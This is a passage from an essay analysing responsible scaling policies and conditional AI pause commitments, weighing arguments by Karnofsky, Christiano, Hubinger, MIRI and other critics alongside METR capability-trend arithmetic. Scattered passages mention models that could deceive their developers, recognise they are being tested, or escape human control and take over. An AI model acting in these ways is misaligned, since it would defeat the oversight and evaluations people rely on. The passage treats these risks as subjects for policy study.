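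Troitskiy argues in *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?* that ambiguity can help negotiators close a deal, and gives the Iran nuclear agreement and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine as examples. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, is probably the most encouraging precedent. Its framers had to satisfy demands that were sometimes incompatible, and according to *Northern Ireland a Generation after Good Friday*, they produced a deal that could mean radically different things to different people. This was especially clear in the provisions on decommissioning, the disposal of illegally held weapons. The parties promised to use any influence they had to achieve it within two years. Unionists refused to share power while the Irish Republican Army (IRA) kept its weapons. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, replied that it had promised only to use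 its influence.

The IRA did not begin to disarm until October 2001, and it took almost a decade for the new institutions to look sustainable. *Cooking the Fudge* (2009) concludes that the ambiguity aided political progress but did not help relations between the two communities. The parties in Northern Ireland could argue for years over what they had promised because the main ceasefires mostly held in the meantime. Responsible scaling policies have existed for about three years, and a developer with a dangerous model already on its servers might not have that long to decide what "adequate" means.

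### What would happen if one side gained the upper hand

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls offered a way to judge whether an agreement of this sort is likely to last. He was addressing the much larger question of how citizens with irreconcilable religions and moral outlooks could share a constitution. In an overlapping consensus, each citizen supports the same principles of justice on moral grounds drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, which resembles a treaty that rival states each keep only while it serves their own interests.

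Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by asking whether each side would still support the arrangement if that side became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Any toleration between them was therefore a modus vivendi, and would have ended once either faith was strong enough to do without it.

Conditional commitments pass this test only in part. Karnofsky promoted a conditional rule, but he would have preferred an immediate pause if everyone had shared his views. In the earlier worked example, the optimist would keep the conditional rule even if free to choose any other. The pessimist would replace it with stricter safeguards, and a skeptic who thought the capability too unlikely to justify the tests would drop it and have no safeguards. An optimist who had signed in good faith might feel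 cheated by either change.

Rawls thought that people who reluctantly accept toleration as a modus vivendi, because the only alternative is endless strife, may come to value it for its own sake. He thought most people's wider beliefs were loose enough to adjust. Something similar could happen with AI safeguards, though the change Rawls described takes generations. Engineers who think extinction is a silly thing to worry about may come to regard testing whether models give weapons advice, and securing their weights, as ordinary good practice.

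An agreement based on self-interest may also be more stable than he claimed. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* challenges his claim that such an agreement must be unstable when power shifts. It uses formal models of self-enforcing democracy, which specify conditions under which self-interested citizens will keep to the rules. The equivalent for an AI company would be a promise it would lose more by breaking than by keeping, perhaps because a law penalises the breach or because customers and staff would leave. The early policies had little outside enforcement, so most of the loss from breaking them would have had to come from damage to the company's reputation.

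Rawls also calls agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless people agree on how to conduct inquiries and assess evidence, because otherwise they can't determine what their principles require in a particular case. He wants citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. But dangerous-capability evaluation is young and contested, so two people could agree on the threshold and the safeguards and still disagree about whether a given test result shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

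### Silence as respect and silence as concealment

Philosophers who think laws need a public justification disagree about whether people must support a law for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who insist on shared or accessible reasons, from convergence theorists, who also accept reasons that people do not share. The designers' case for conditional commitments is easier to defend on the convergence view, because they hoped to attract people whose reasons had little in common.

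On that view, leaving the reasons out can be a form of respect. An engineer who finds talk of extinction absurd can help write a test for weapons advice without pretending to be afraid, and someone who expects a catastrophe can support the test without conceding that the danger is remote. They can do something useful without either having to recant or lose a public argument first. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described a similar agreement in the 1940s, when people of violently opposed ideologies accepted a list of human rights provided that nobody asked them why.

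The objection is that silence about reasons can mislead the employees, legislators and members of the public who rely on the agreement. A tenant who has won in court doesn't much care about the judges' theories of contract, because the tenant already has the judgment. A commitment about future models has yet to be carried out, and a company's reasons for making it are evidence of whether the company will keep it. A company that signs because it wants the safeguards may well stop when the commitment requires it. One that signs to ward off regulation, or because it is sure the trigger will never be met, has less reason to stop.

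Leaving a commitment's terms unclear does more harm than leaving its reasons unstated. If a pessimist reads a policy as a firm promise to pause and an optimist reads it as a statement of intent, both may welcome it, and the pessimist may stop pressing for a law that would make the promise binding. Sunstein recognised that agreement on an abstraction can hide deep disagreement about particular cases. Readers of Anthropic's first policy later disagreed about how firmly the company had promised to pause.

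A developer can reasonably leave its views on extinction out of a conditional commitment. It has much less excuse for leaving out who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, what evidence they will use, and whether the company will stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Omitting these details might attract a few more signatories, but only ones who would have refused had they known what they were signing.

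## Why some who fear catastrophe accept the bargain

Some of the strongest support for conditional commitments came from people who thought the world should already be slowing AI down. Four of them made the case publicly in the autumn of 2023: Karnofsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab who wrote "Aim for Conditional AI Pauses". They compared the commitments with what they thought would happen otherwise, which they mostly expected to be worse.

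All four had a stake in the idea. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, the anonymous researcher's employer would have been subject to any pause, and Karnofsky and Christiano had spent months promoting the idea. But Karnofsky and Christiano said they would prefer something much stricter if they could get it.

### The pause they wanted and the pause they expected

In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October 2023, Karnofsky described the pause he would choose if everyone shared his view of the risk, which he put at between 10 and 90 percent. Regulation would stop work worldwide on more capable general-purpose AI, the algorithms behind it and the chips used for the largest training runs. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then stop again. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for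 decades.

He hadn't believed this a few years earlier. By 2023, existing models were good enough for researchers to learn a great deal about alignment from them, and he could no longer rule out that a modest increase in scale would cause a catastrophe. Developers also kept finding cheap ways to improve models they had already trained. If someone stole a model's weights and spread them widely, such improvements could later make that model dangerous.

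Karnofsky feared that campaigning for this pause would produce a badly designed "partial pause" instead. Researchers might move from countries that stopped AI development to countries that had not. A temporary ban on large training runs might end in the burst of progress described earlier, perhaps because people decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Rules with enough loopholes would work like an honour system, in which the most worried people left AI development and the least worried raced ahead.

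He was open to some imperfect pauses. If the United States passed a law with broad public support against training runs larger than the biggest of the day, he thought the result would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. The law would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and nobody enforced it properly. He had little confidence in either judgment, but they suggest that he cared more about whether a pause would last than whether it was complete.

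Christiano reasoned similarly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that if protective measures didn't improve, the only question would be when to stop. But pausing large training runs only in the West might push development into countries with laxer rules and allow faster catch-up later, when more hardware was available. He considered the current risk low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to greater danger.

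In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused people in AI safety of endorsing RSPs more loudly than they stated their belief that progress should stop. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a sufficient pause would mean asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and manufacture the leading AI chips, to mostly shut down. He said that if he ran the United States, he would probably slow scaling considerably, but that without strong international coordination he would mainly want safety standards similar to RSPs. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed out that anyone running the United States would be in a great position to seek that coordination.

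### A wider coalition

Karnofsky didn't think he could build a large coalition for the pause he wanted, because views on AI risk were "all over the map". He hoped a conditional pause would attract three groups that would reject an immediate one: people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safeguards to keep up, and people who thought the risks fairly small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead.

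He said all three groups should support RSPs, but he didn't give each group's reasons separately. People who put America's lead first are probably the hardest to persuade, because the rule might stop American developers just as the capability arrives. They might accept the testing and the security against theft but refuse the pause.

The anonymous researcher thought most people could accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system. People would then argue about which systems were dangerous enough, and opposition would shrink as the condition became less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. A conditional rule also didn't require anyone to give up something they were already doing.

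Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, similarly argued that companies and governments are usually more willing to sacrifice value they might have in the future than value they have now, so it is easier to get a strict promise about models that don't exist yet. He also thought the approach could reduce conflict with advocates of open-source AI and with people who doubted that language models would ever match human abilities.

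This persuasively explains why people sign. But the future value a company readily gives up becomes present value when the condition is met, and Hubinger's argument implies that the company will then be much less willing to give it up. A coalition built this way needs something to keep its members committed later, such as a law, or evidence alarming enough to change what they want.

Karnofsky has since revised this part of his position. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, though he still supports the broader project. Hubinger, now head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, was still defending the company's thresholds after it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Christiano and the anonymous researcher do not appear to have publicly reversed their positions.

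### A precedent for stopping

In 2023, Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that the world needed to prepare for a pause. They could revise the conditions afterwards. A pessimist can therefore agree that a model able to help terrorists build weapons would justify a pause, and still argue that other conditions justify stopping sooner. Karnofsky also expected good regulation to be very hard to design, and he wanted somebody to attempt a version, find its faults and try again.

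Hubinger argued that anyone who calls for a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably knows what would have to happen for it to end. He told pause advocates to get that condition written into responsible scaling policies (RSPs), because companies and governments could act on "enact an RSP" but didn't know how to respond to a vague call to pause. He thought that even a full stop would most likely come through RSPs whose conditions were practically impossible to meet.

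A worried reader argued to Christiano that a catastrophe could come from a danger nobody had thought of, and that this was reason enough to stop. Christiano agreed that the concern was legitimate but said that nobody could "move the burden of proof by fiat", because governments and developers had to be persuaded. He thought there was a small but real risk even below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protection around any system bigger than LLaMA, a model Meta had released earlier that year. But he wasn't the median voter, so he would give his opinion and then look for a workable compromise.

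All this assumes that later revisions will mostly make the conditions stricter. They probably will if frightening evidence accumulates and the public demands action. But a company under pressure from competitors can also use revisions to loosen the conditions.

### Pressure to build safeguards early

A promise can also be useful before anyone has to stop. Christiano thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made important protective work urgent and a pause more likely if that work fell behind. Outsiders could also argue about whether a published plan was adequate and press for a better one, which was hard to do with a vague promise to be safe.

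Hubinger described how this pressure might work for the most dangerous models. He distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought careful engineers could already make capability evaluations reliable by fine-tuning the model (training it further) to bring out the ability. Nobody knew how to make safety evaluations reliable. He therefore wanted policies to state openly that they lacked a safety evaluation for models capable of taking over.

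In his story of how things could go well, early models pass because they are too weak to take over. Governments see the companies' policies working and turn them into binding law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to understand models well enough to tell whether a model is deceiving them, and governments make that understanding a condition of further scaling. A company that can't meet the condition has to stop scaling and move its resources into interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

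Hubinger called this one possible story and said he didn't expect it to happen by default. It requires governments to act and researchers to solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve. One commenter feared that a company under pressure would fill the gap with whatever test it could pass. Hubinger replied that any measure of understanding written down in 2023 would be easy to game, so it was better to wait. Both worries seem reasonable, but they support opposite choices about whether to define a test now.

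Christiano based his estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk on a similar sequence. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe. Realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause once their safeguards were clearly inadequate. Even so, he thought it fair to object that private companies imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction are not being "responsible", and he wasn't sure the name was a good one.

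Greenblatt gave similar rough numbers. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 35 percent, though he warned that he hadn't thought hard about the figure, and said well-implemented RSPs could bring the risk below 5 percent. But he meant RSPs required by a regulator, so his estimate, like Christiano's, isn't much evidence about voluntary policies.

Some evidence supports the more modest claim that promises create urgency. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy led the company to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have.

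### A pause at a better time

The anonymous researcher thought a conditional pause was better than an immediate temporary one, even setting aside how hard either would be to achieve, so they saw it as more than a compromise with the optimists. The immediate pause they considered was a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. They supposed that the resources needed to build something catastrophic would fall about threefold each year, so the ban would have to cover smaller and smaller models until somebody broke it or governments replaced it with other rules.

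A later pause would let safety researchers work with stronger models, which the essay's author considered a huge advantage for many kinds of alignment research. Society would also have had more practice dealing with misuse. The author was very uncertain about whether the pause would also last longer, but thought it might, because people would be more willing to stop as models improved and the evidence of danger became easier to see. Waiting could then increase the total time for research.

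The essay's example of a trigger was a model that could complete 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80 percent reliability. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that the associated risks wouldn't arise. The threshold could be lower if that seemed too late. The author took seriously the objections that progress might speed up after a pause and that less cautious developers might catch up during one, but thought it would be worse not to stop when a model looked very dangerous.

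*Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarising the debate, discussed the essay under the heading "surgical pause". In this version, leading labs use up their lead over competitors by doing safety work when it matters most. In theory, one lab could do this alone, but it would need a lead and would have to recognise the right moment.

The essayist said that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change their view of pausing, because what mattered was whether a pause led to a better outcome than not pausing. People's estimates of doom therefore don't determine which policies they support. Two people who both put the risk at 50 percent can disagree about when to pause if one thinks research on stronger models will help a lot and the other thinks building those models is the main danger.

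Karnofsky was closer to the second of these views. He wanted to pause immediately and thought that even slightly larger models added to the risk, so for him a later pause was mostly a concession. Another participant in the debate objected that waiting was unrealistic because climate and arms-control treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that began only after the warning signs appeared would be too late. A conditional pause could meet that objection if governments put the necessary arrangements in place in advance, but they would have to do so before they had the evidence that was supposed to persuade them.

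Christiano also expected a coordinated slowdown to need clearer evidence of risk. He didn't know whether a long pause would be possible even then. But if leading developers had already stopped and had years of experience with dangerous systems, anyone who claimed to have solved the problem would face intense scrutiny. He thought that if the danger were understood well enough, there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the world could hold off for many more years. So he was counting on clear, early warnings and on governments responding to them.

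### Whether half a measure crowds out a whole one

The obvious danger for a pessimist is that governments will see RSPs and decide the problem is under control. Karnofsky raised this himself in 2023. Governments might not regulate, or might copy the companies' policies into law and stop there.

He replied that if there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted, governments would treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If there wasn't, he thought having conditional pauses in those standards at all would be a major benefit. He concluded that the risk was fairly low, and he disliked fighting an improvement on the grounds that people might mistake it for a solution. METR had also said from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Karnofsky thought binding rules should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

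This reply works only if the policies don't affect how much political support there is. A commenter on Hubinger's essay rejected that assumption. The commenter wrote that the chances of a moratorium or a licensing system "are not independent of our actions" and fell whenever respected groups called such measures unrealistic. The commenter would have been more sympathetic if supporters of RSPs had said plainly that a moratorium would be great and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. Karnofsky's essay, published later that month, came fairly close to saying this.

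Christiano thought RSPs made regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he believed the opposite. In his view, they gave regulators information about what companies already did, provided practice with the procedures a law would need, and made it respectable to say that serious precautions might be necessary. He said he was not a policy expert, but that people who knew more about policy had broadly agreed with him. He had mostly seen RSPs proposed where the likely alternative was less action.

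Hubinger argued that political influence can grow as people use it. He noted that American presidents who get their programmes through Congress tend to gain influence, and said early agreements on AI could build momentum in the same way. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest were going ahead without it, because the solution was obvious. A commenter on Christiano's post added that governments can always change their minds, and that it is easier to give an existing regulator more work than to abolish it.

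The evidence about presidents is suggestive at best, since popularity may help a president both pass laws and gain influence. Momentum also helps only if legislators want to keep going, and those who think they have dealt with AI may well turn to something else.

In the earlier worked example, a pessimist with little faith in the triggers and safeguards had more reason to hold out for a stricter rule. But accepting the conditional rule might only reduce the chance of getting a stricter one. Suppose that chance is 30 percent if the pessimist refuses, and that the conditional response would avert only a fifth of the harm. With the example's other numbers, accepting is a mistake only if it cuts the chance below about 21 percent.

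Williams and Freund report that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' policies. This counts against the fear that voluntary policies would prevent regulation altogether. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation amounted to requiring developers to have a policy like an RSP. No government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. That looks a lot like the outcome he had warned about in 2023, but it is also what he would have expected if political will was weak and the companies' policies were the best that anyone could get. He had found that governments were much more willing to require what developers already did, and developers had promised to pause if they lacked safeguards but had not yet done so.

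## Why others who fear catastrophe reject it

Some people fear an AI catastrophe as much as Karnofsky and Christiano do but think the bargain was a mistake. They expect its triggers to fire too late or not at all. They also object that the designers bargained only with people less worried about AI than themselves.

### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the doubt about timing in 2017, before the policies existed, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He drew on an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but students were far less likely to react when the people around them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought they held back because they were afraid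 of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people readily react to one because everyone knows that leaving is now acceptable.

He thought nothing would do the same job for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly every kind of thinking. People who planned to start worrying when it came closer would therefore keep waiting. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his prediction that they would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

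A conditional commitment is meant to supply the missing warning. If companies and governments agree beforehand that a certain test result means they should stop, that removes much of the embarrassment of stopping. But the warning doesn't help if it comes too late, and if a safeguard takes years to build, the warning has to come years before the safeguard is needed.

### How much warning a slow safeguard needs

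METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose that a safeguard takes 24 months to build and that the developer starts work when the trigger fires. In the meantime, time horizons double 24 ÷ 3.6 times, or about 6.7 times, and 2 to the power of 6.7 is about 100. The trigger therefore has to fire about 100-fold below the dangerous level. More generally, the margin is 2^(*s*/*g*), where *s* is the number of months the safeguard takes and *g* is the number of months per doubling. METR's older estimate of *g*, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's commentary from early 2026, was seven months.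 The change makes an enormous difference to slow safeguards:

| Time needed to build the safeguard | Margin at 7 months per doubling | Margin at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, time horizons will reach 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work, in two years. So if a danger appears below that level and its safeguard takes 24 months, the trigger should already have fired. If the danger appears when models can do a month's work, the trigger should have fired at a time horizon of less than two hours, which the best models passed in 2025.

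METR's estimate of the growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the margin for a 24-month safeguard between 67-fold and 170-fold. The time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

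In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks are weak evidence about real work. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If that gap stayed constant, it would postpone the danger by about a year and a half without changing the margin, which depends only on the growth rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because the length of the tasks models could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. If that continues, developers have more time, but the finding rests on only four months of data from one company. The early-2026 commentary had also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figures showed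 no slowdown.

A better reason not to take the figure of 100 literally comes from METR (2026), which warned in January that speculating about time horizons of months or years "is fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. A software time horizon also doesn't measure how well a model could coach a terrorist. The calculation can't establish where to set a trigger for biological weapons, but it shows how quickly a delay in building safeguards turns into a very large margin.

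### What can go wrong before the trigger fires

A rule that restricts only the release of a model doesn't cover its training or its use by the developer's own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy on halting development a score of 50 percent for a similar reason. The company promised to halt if a model passed the "critical" threshold before the company had specified safeguards for that level. By then, a critically dangerous model would already exist. The policy also required the company only to specify the safeguards, not to prove that they were sufficient.

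A dangerous model can do harm even if it is never released. Someone might steal it, or it might speed up the company's own AI research enough to bring the next danger sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt, argues that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people use computers as well as how they train new models, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

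In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) compares rules of this kind to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is would be unwise to try it, because the brakes might be weaker than expected. Westover adds that if thieves steal a company's research methods, not just its models, they can build the dangerous model themselves, even if the company never does.

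Abilities may also jump. Progress in algorithms cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year on average, but single advances can be larger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut it 7.2-fold. An advance of that size would have used up the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy.

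Tests may fail to show that a model has reached the capability level that triggers a commitment. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that METR's estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. But the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. A developer whose commitment took effect at 20 hours could not have told whether the model had reached that point.

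Harder tests would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models also now often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A LessWrong commenter described the general problem in 2023, writing that it would be nice to make commitments conditional on risks, but that these commitments are conditional on the risks people notice.

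All of these failures lower *d*, the chance in the earlier example that the response comes in time and works. A pessimist who expects several of them may well think *d* is closer to 0.1 than to 0.8.

### Whether buffers and preparation are enough

Defenders of conditional commitments knew that triggers could be late and recommended setting them below the dangerous level, but a modest buffer doesn't last long. At the average rate that Scher and colleagues give, better algorithms alone would use up a sixfold margin in about 20 months, and developers also keep adding chips. The pace may be rising too. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double the pace, a buffer would last about half as long.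 METR thought that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the increase.

A much larger buffer would solve this, but a trigger set 100 times below the danger level would fire on models that nearly everyone regards as harmless, and optimists would no longer have a reason to accept it. If safeguards take a long time to put in place, a rule that applies early enough to satisfy pessimists is hard to distinguish from one that requires safeguards now.

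Early-warning tests have a better record than the pessimists' argument might suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. These announcements did not depend on a catastrophe happening first. But those warnings mostly required safeguards that developers already knew how to build, and a warning is much less useful when nobody knows how to respond to it.

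Preparation is the most effective of these replies. If a developer has done 18 months of a 24-month security project before the trigger fires, only six months of work remain, and the margin falls from 100-fold to about threefold. The work comes early, which bothers the optimists, but in principle a company could prepare quite thoroughly for thefts and jailbreaks. It can't prepare in the same way for a system much smarter than its makers, because nobody has worked out what the safeguard would be. If alignment turned out to need ten more years of research, the required margin, by the same formula, would be about ten billion, which no trigger could provide.

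The arithmetic also leaves out the developer's commitment to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Unlike a safeguard, a pause takes no time to build. If the developer does stop when the trigger is met, it can spend the next 24 months on the safeguard while its models get no more capable. The margin then only has to cover the interval between tests and any progress before the halt. With tests every six months, the margin needed is about threefold.

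The argument for a late trigger depends heavily on whether the pause would happen and last, and those who reject conditional commitments doubt both. Westover finds it hard to believe a company that says it will stop once the situation is dangerous. A company that makes sacrifices to slow down now shows that it is serious, and gives governments time to coordinate. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A developer that needs 24 months would be asking its competitors and its government to accept a very long wait just when its newest model looked most valuable.

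I expect this to matter less for weapons advice, the example Karnofsky used to explain the idea, because the safeguards are known and the pause might be short. The replies are much weaker for the loss of control that MIRI fears most.

### A compromise with one side

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. Simeon Campos, who had been helping standards bodies write rules for AI, replied that this was plainly wrong, since RSPs had met strong resistance from people who wanted more caution. Another reader pointed out, and Karnofsky confirmed, that the people he had in mind were the three groups he listed, all less worried than he was or more concerned with other things.

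Campos replied that in that case, the accurate claim was that RSPs were a good compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. He said it was meaningless to call something a compromise while ignoring everyone on the other side. By the same method, he argued, he could call global limits on computing power a robustly good compromise with everyone who disagreed with him, and add a footnote saying that this meant only people more pessimistic than he was.

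Karnofsky answered that, as things stood, compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. This was a sensible judgment about power in 2023, because AI companies could refuse to adopt a policy and governments could refuse to require one, while moratorium supporters had no comparable veto. Karnofsky also preferred a global pause, so the compromise was made with some regard for the pessimists' concerns. But other pessimists hadn't asked him to represent them, and many would have insisted on more.

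He said his reasoning also depended on the circumstances. Westover reports that many people in the AI industry are now calling for slower progress at the frontier. If the political obstacles have weakened, there is less reason to make concessions mainly to the people who want less caution.

Another LessWrong reader objected to any compromise. If someone wants to kill you, the reader wrote, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. The reader admitted that the comparison was extreme, though perhaps not by much. Dario Amodei had estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that the technology his company was building would cause a massive catastrophe or human extinction. The reader thought the terms "compromise" and "middle ground" made a race towards people's probable deaths seem sensible to them.

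Karnofsky replied more narrowly that being a compromise counted in a proposal's favour, because it could attract more people, but didn't settle whether the proposal was good. That seems right, but it doesn't answer most of the reader's complaint. Someone facing a danger they can't stop may have good reason to accept a partial reduction in it without agreeing that the person creating the danger is behaving reasonably, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The limb example is a persuasive reason to withhold that agreement but a weaker reason to refuse the reduction, because refusing to negotiate only helps if you can get away.

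Pessimists also questioned how much these commitments offered them. One commenter summed up Anthropic's policy as a promise to plan ahead a bit, take the precautions the company thought sensible, and pause when it thought a pause was a good idea. Another said the security requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could finish whenever it chose, and couldn't imagine the company wanting to continue but being unable to. A defender replied that Anthropic had promised to wait if a model was ready before the required security was. They didn't agree, and one of them set up a prediction market on whether such a pause would happen.

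### The charge that RSPs made a moratorium look extreme

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, whose essay accused supporters of RSPs of hiding their real views, wrote that when they campaigned, people kept telling them they were a minority even within AI safety, because so many others in the field seemed to accept continued scaling. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The phrase "pragmatic middle ground", which METR later dropped, similarly put a moratorium at one extreme and doing nothing at the other. Leahy and Alfour said AI companies used this against them in meetings.

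A proposal's position on such a scale can affect its chances. One commenter considered a full stop the reasonable and moderate position, but still suggested that Leahy and Alfour might be useful as a radical flank, a group whose stronger demands make moderate ones look more acceptable. If so, the benefit goes mainly to the moderates, because campaigners for a moratorium make RSPs easier to adopt while gaining a reputation for being unreasonable.

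The accusation of dishonesty is harder to sustain. Another commenter compared RSP supporters to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance. That is dishonest only if the person hides the preference for $20. A different reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour were wrong to treat their disagreement as concealment.

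The critics' evidence consists mostly of their own conversations, and nobody can test whether a moratorium would have gained more support in 2023 without responsible scaling policies (RSPs). The policies plausibly made the critics' work harder, but it is much less clear that they prevented a moratorium, which already had few powerful supporters.

### What the refusers want instead

Many critics want to reverse the burden of proof. A typical trigger lets a developer continue until the evidence shows that a model is, or might be, dangerous. These critics would instead require evidence that the next step is safe before the developer continues. The two rules differ only when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the confidence interval that ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In such cases, the typical trigger allows the developer to go on, while the critics' rule requires it to stop.

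A critic of Anthropic's first policy described the existing approach as "just keep going until we can prove" that a model is highly dangerous, and thought governments might accept something stricter. A defender answered that a good RSP would also require a strong argument for safety before each risky step. The defender thought Anthropic already had such an argument for its current models, which were probably safe because they had failed the tests for dangerous abilities. The defender put the overall risk below 1 percent as long as that argument held, but said the argument would obviously fail at some point.

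Another objection concerns who decides when it is safe to proceed. A commenter defending the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause warned against assuming that a pause will end once the right measures are ready, since there might be no such measures. The commenter wanted developers to have to satisfy an outside body, because a company that pauses until it believes things are safe is still under the competitive pressure that made it hurry in the first place.

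Westover doubts that even this would be enough. The proposal he criticises would require a company to convince independent auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development if it can't. But he says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to let companies proceed, and they might approve dangerous models. He acknowledges that they might also be too cautious and delay development for too long.

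#### Campos's risk limits

Campos wanted AI companies to borrow from industries that already manage dangerous technology. Besides listing warning signs in a reactor, a nuclear regulator sets a limit on how likely an accident may be, and the operator has to show that the plant meets it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and the best operating plants achieve about 1 in a million.

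RSPs did not state how much risk was acceptable. Campos asked why a policy should depend on whether a model could help the majority of people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon, and whether it would be fine if the model could help only 10 percent of them. Answering that requires first setting a limit on risk, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. Such a limit would also let outsiders see whether a company had loosened its standards.

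Campos also objected that RSPs didn't require a systematic search for risks, even though the worst nuclear accidents had taken engineers by surprise. METR's outline also allowed what he called a "white knight clause", which lets a developer continue if it thinks it must because a less responsible one would otherwise get ahead. Anthropic's version of the clause was weaker, but Campos thought any such clause destroyed the commitment, since every company believes it is one of the good ones.

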